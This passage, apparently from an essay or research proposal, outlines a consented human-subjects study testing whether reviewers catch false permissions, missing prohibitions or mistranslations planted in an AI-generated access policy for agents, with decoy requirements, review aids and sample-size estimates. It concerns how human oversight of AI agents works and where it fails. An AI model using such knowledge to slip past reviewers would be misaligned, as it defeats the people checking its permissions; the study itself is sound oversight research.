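Researchers could measure all this while deceiving only people who have agreed to take part. They would invent a company with a specification, tickets, a staff directory and a list of contractors, then generate a policy from about 60 requirements. Each participant would review a copy in which one requirement was false. Participants would consent beforehand but learn the study's exact purpose only afterwards.

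The falsehood should be a false permission in some copies and a widened definition, a missing prohibition or an excessive restriction in others. Some copies should instead contain a mistranslation by the generator. An aid that helps people find mistranslations may not help them find false requirements, and a study that didn't separate the two would hide this. The researchers should also include a few genuine requirements that look odd, such as access for a real outside auditor, and count how often reviewers reject them. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

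Separate groups would read the documents, read the policy or approve changes one at a time, either unaided or with one of the aids in the table. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a useful precedent, in which 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or deny an agent's actions. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts organised differently, so any difference between their results should come from the organisation.

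The study would have to be fairly large. If an aid raised the share of reviewers who catch the falsehood from 20 to 40 percent, the researchers would need about 82 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testing four aids against no aid would take 410 people for one of the three review tasks. Planting several falsehoods in each copy would reduce that number, but anyone who found one would start looking for more, and real reviewers seldom get such a warning.

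Participants should also be able to search the contractor list or ask the fictional payroll department, and the researchers should record who does. If hardly anyone catches the false contractor without doing either, a company would gain more from sending each new permission to the department it concerns than from giving its security engineers a better screen.
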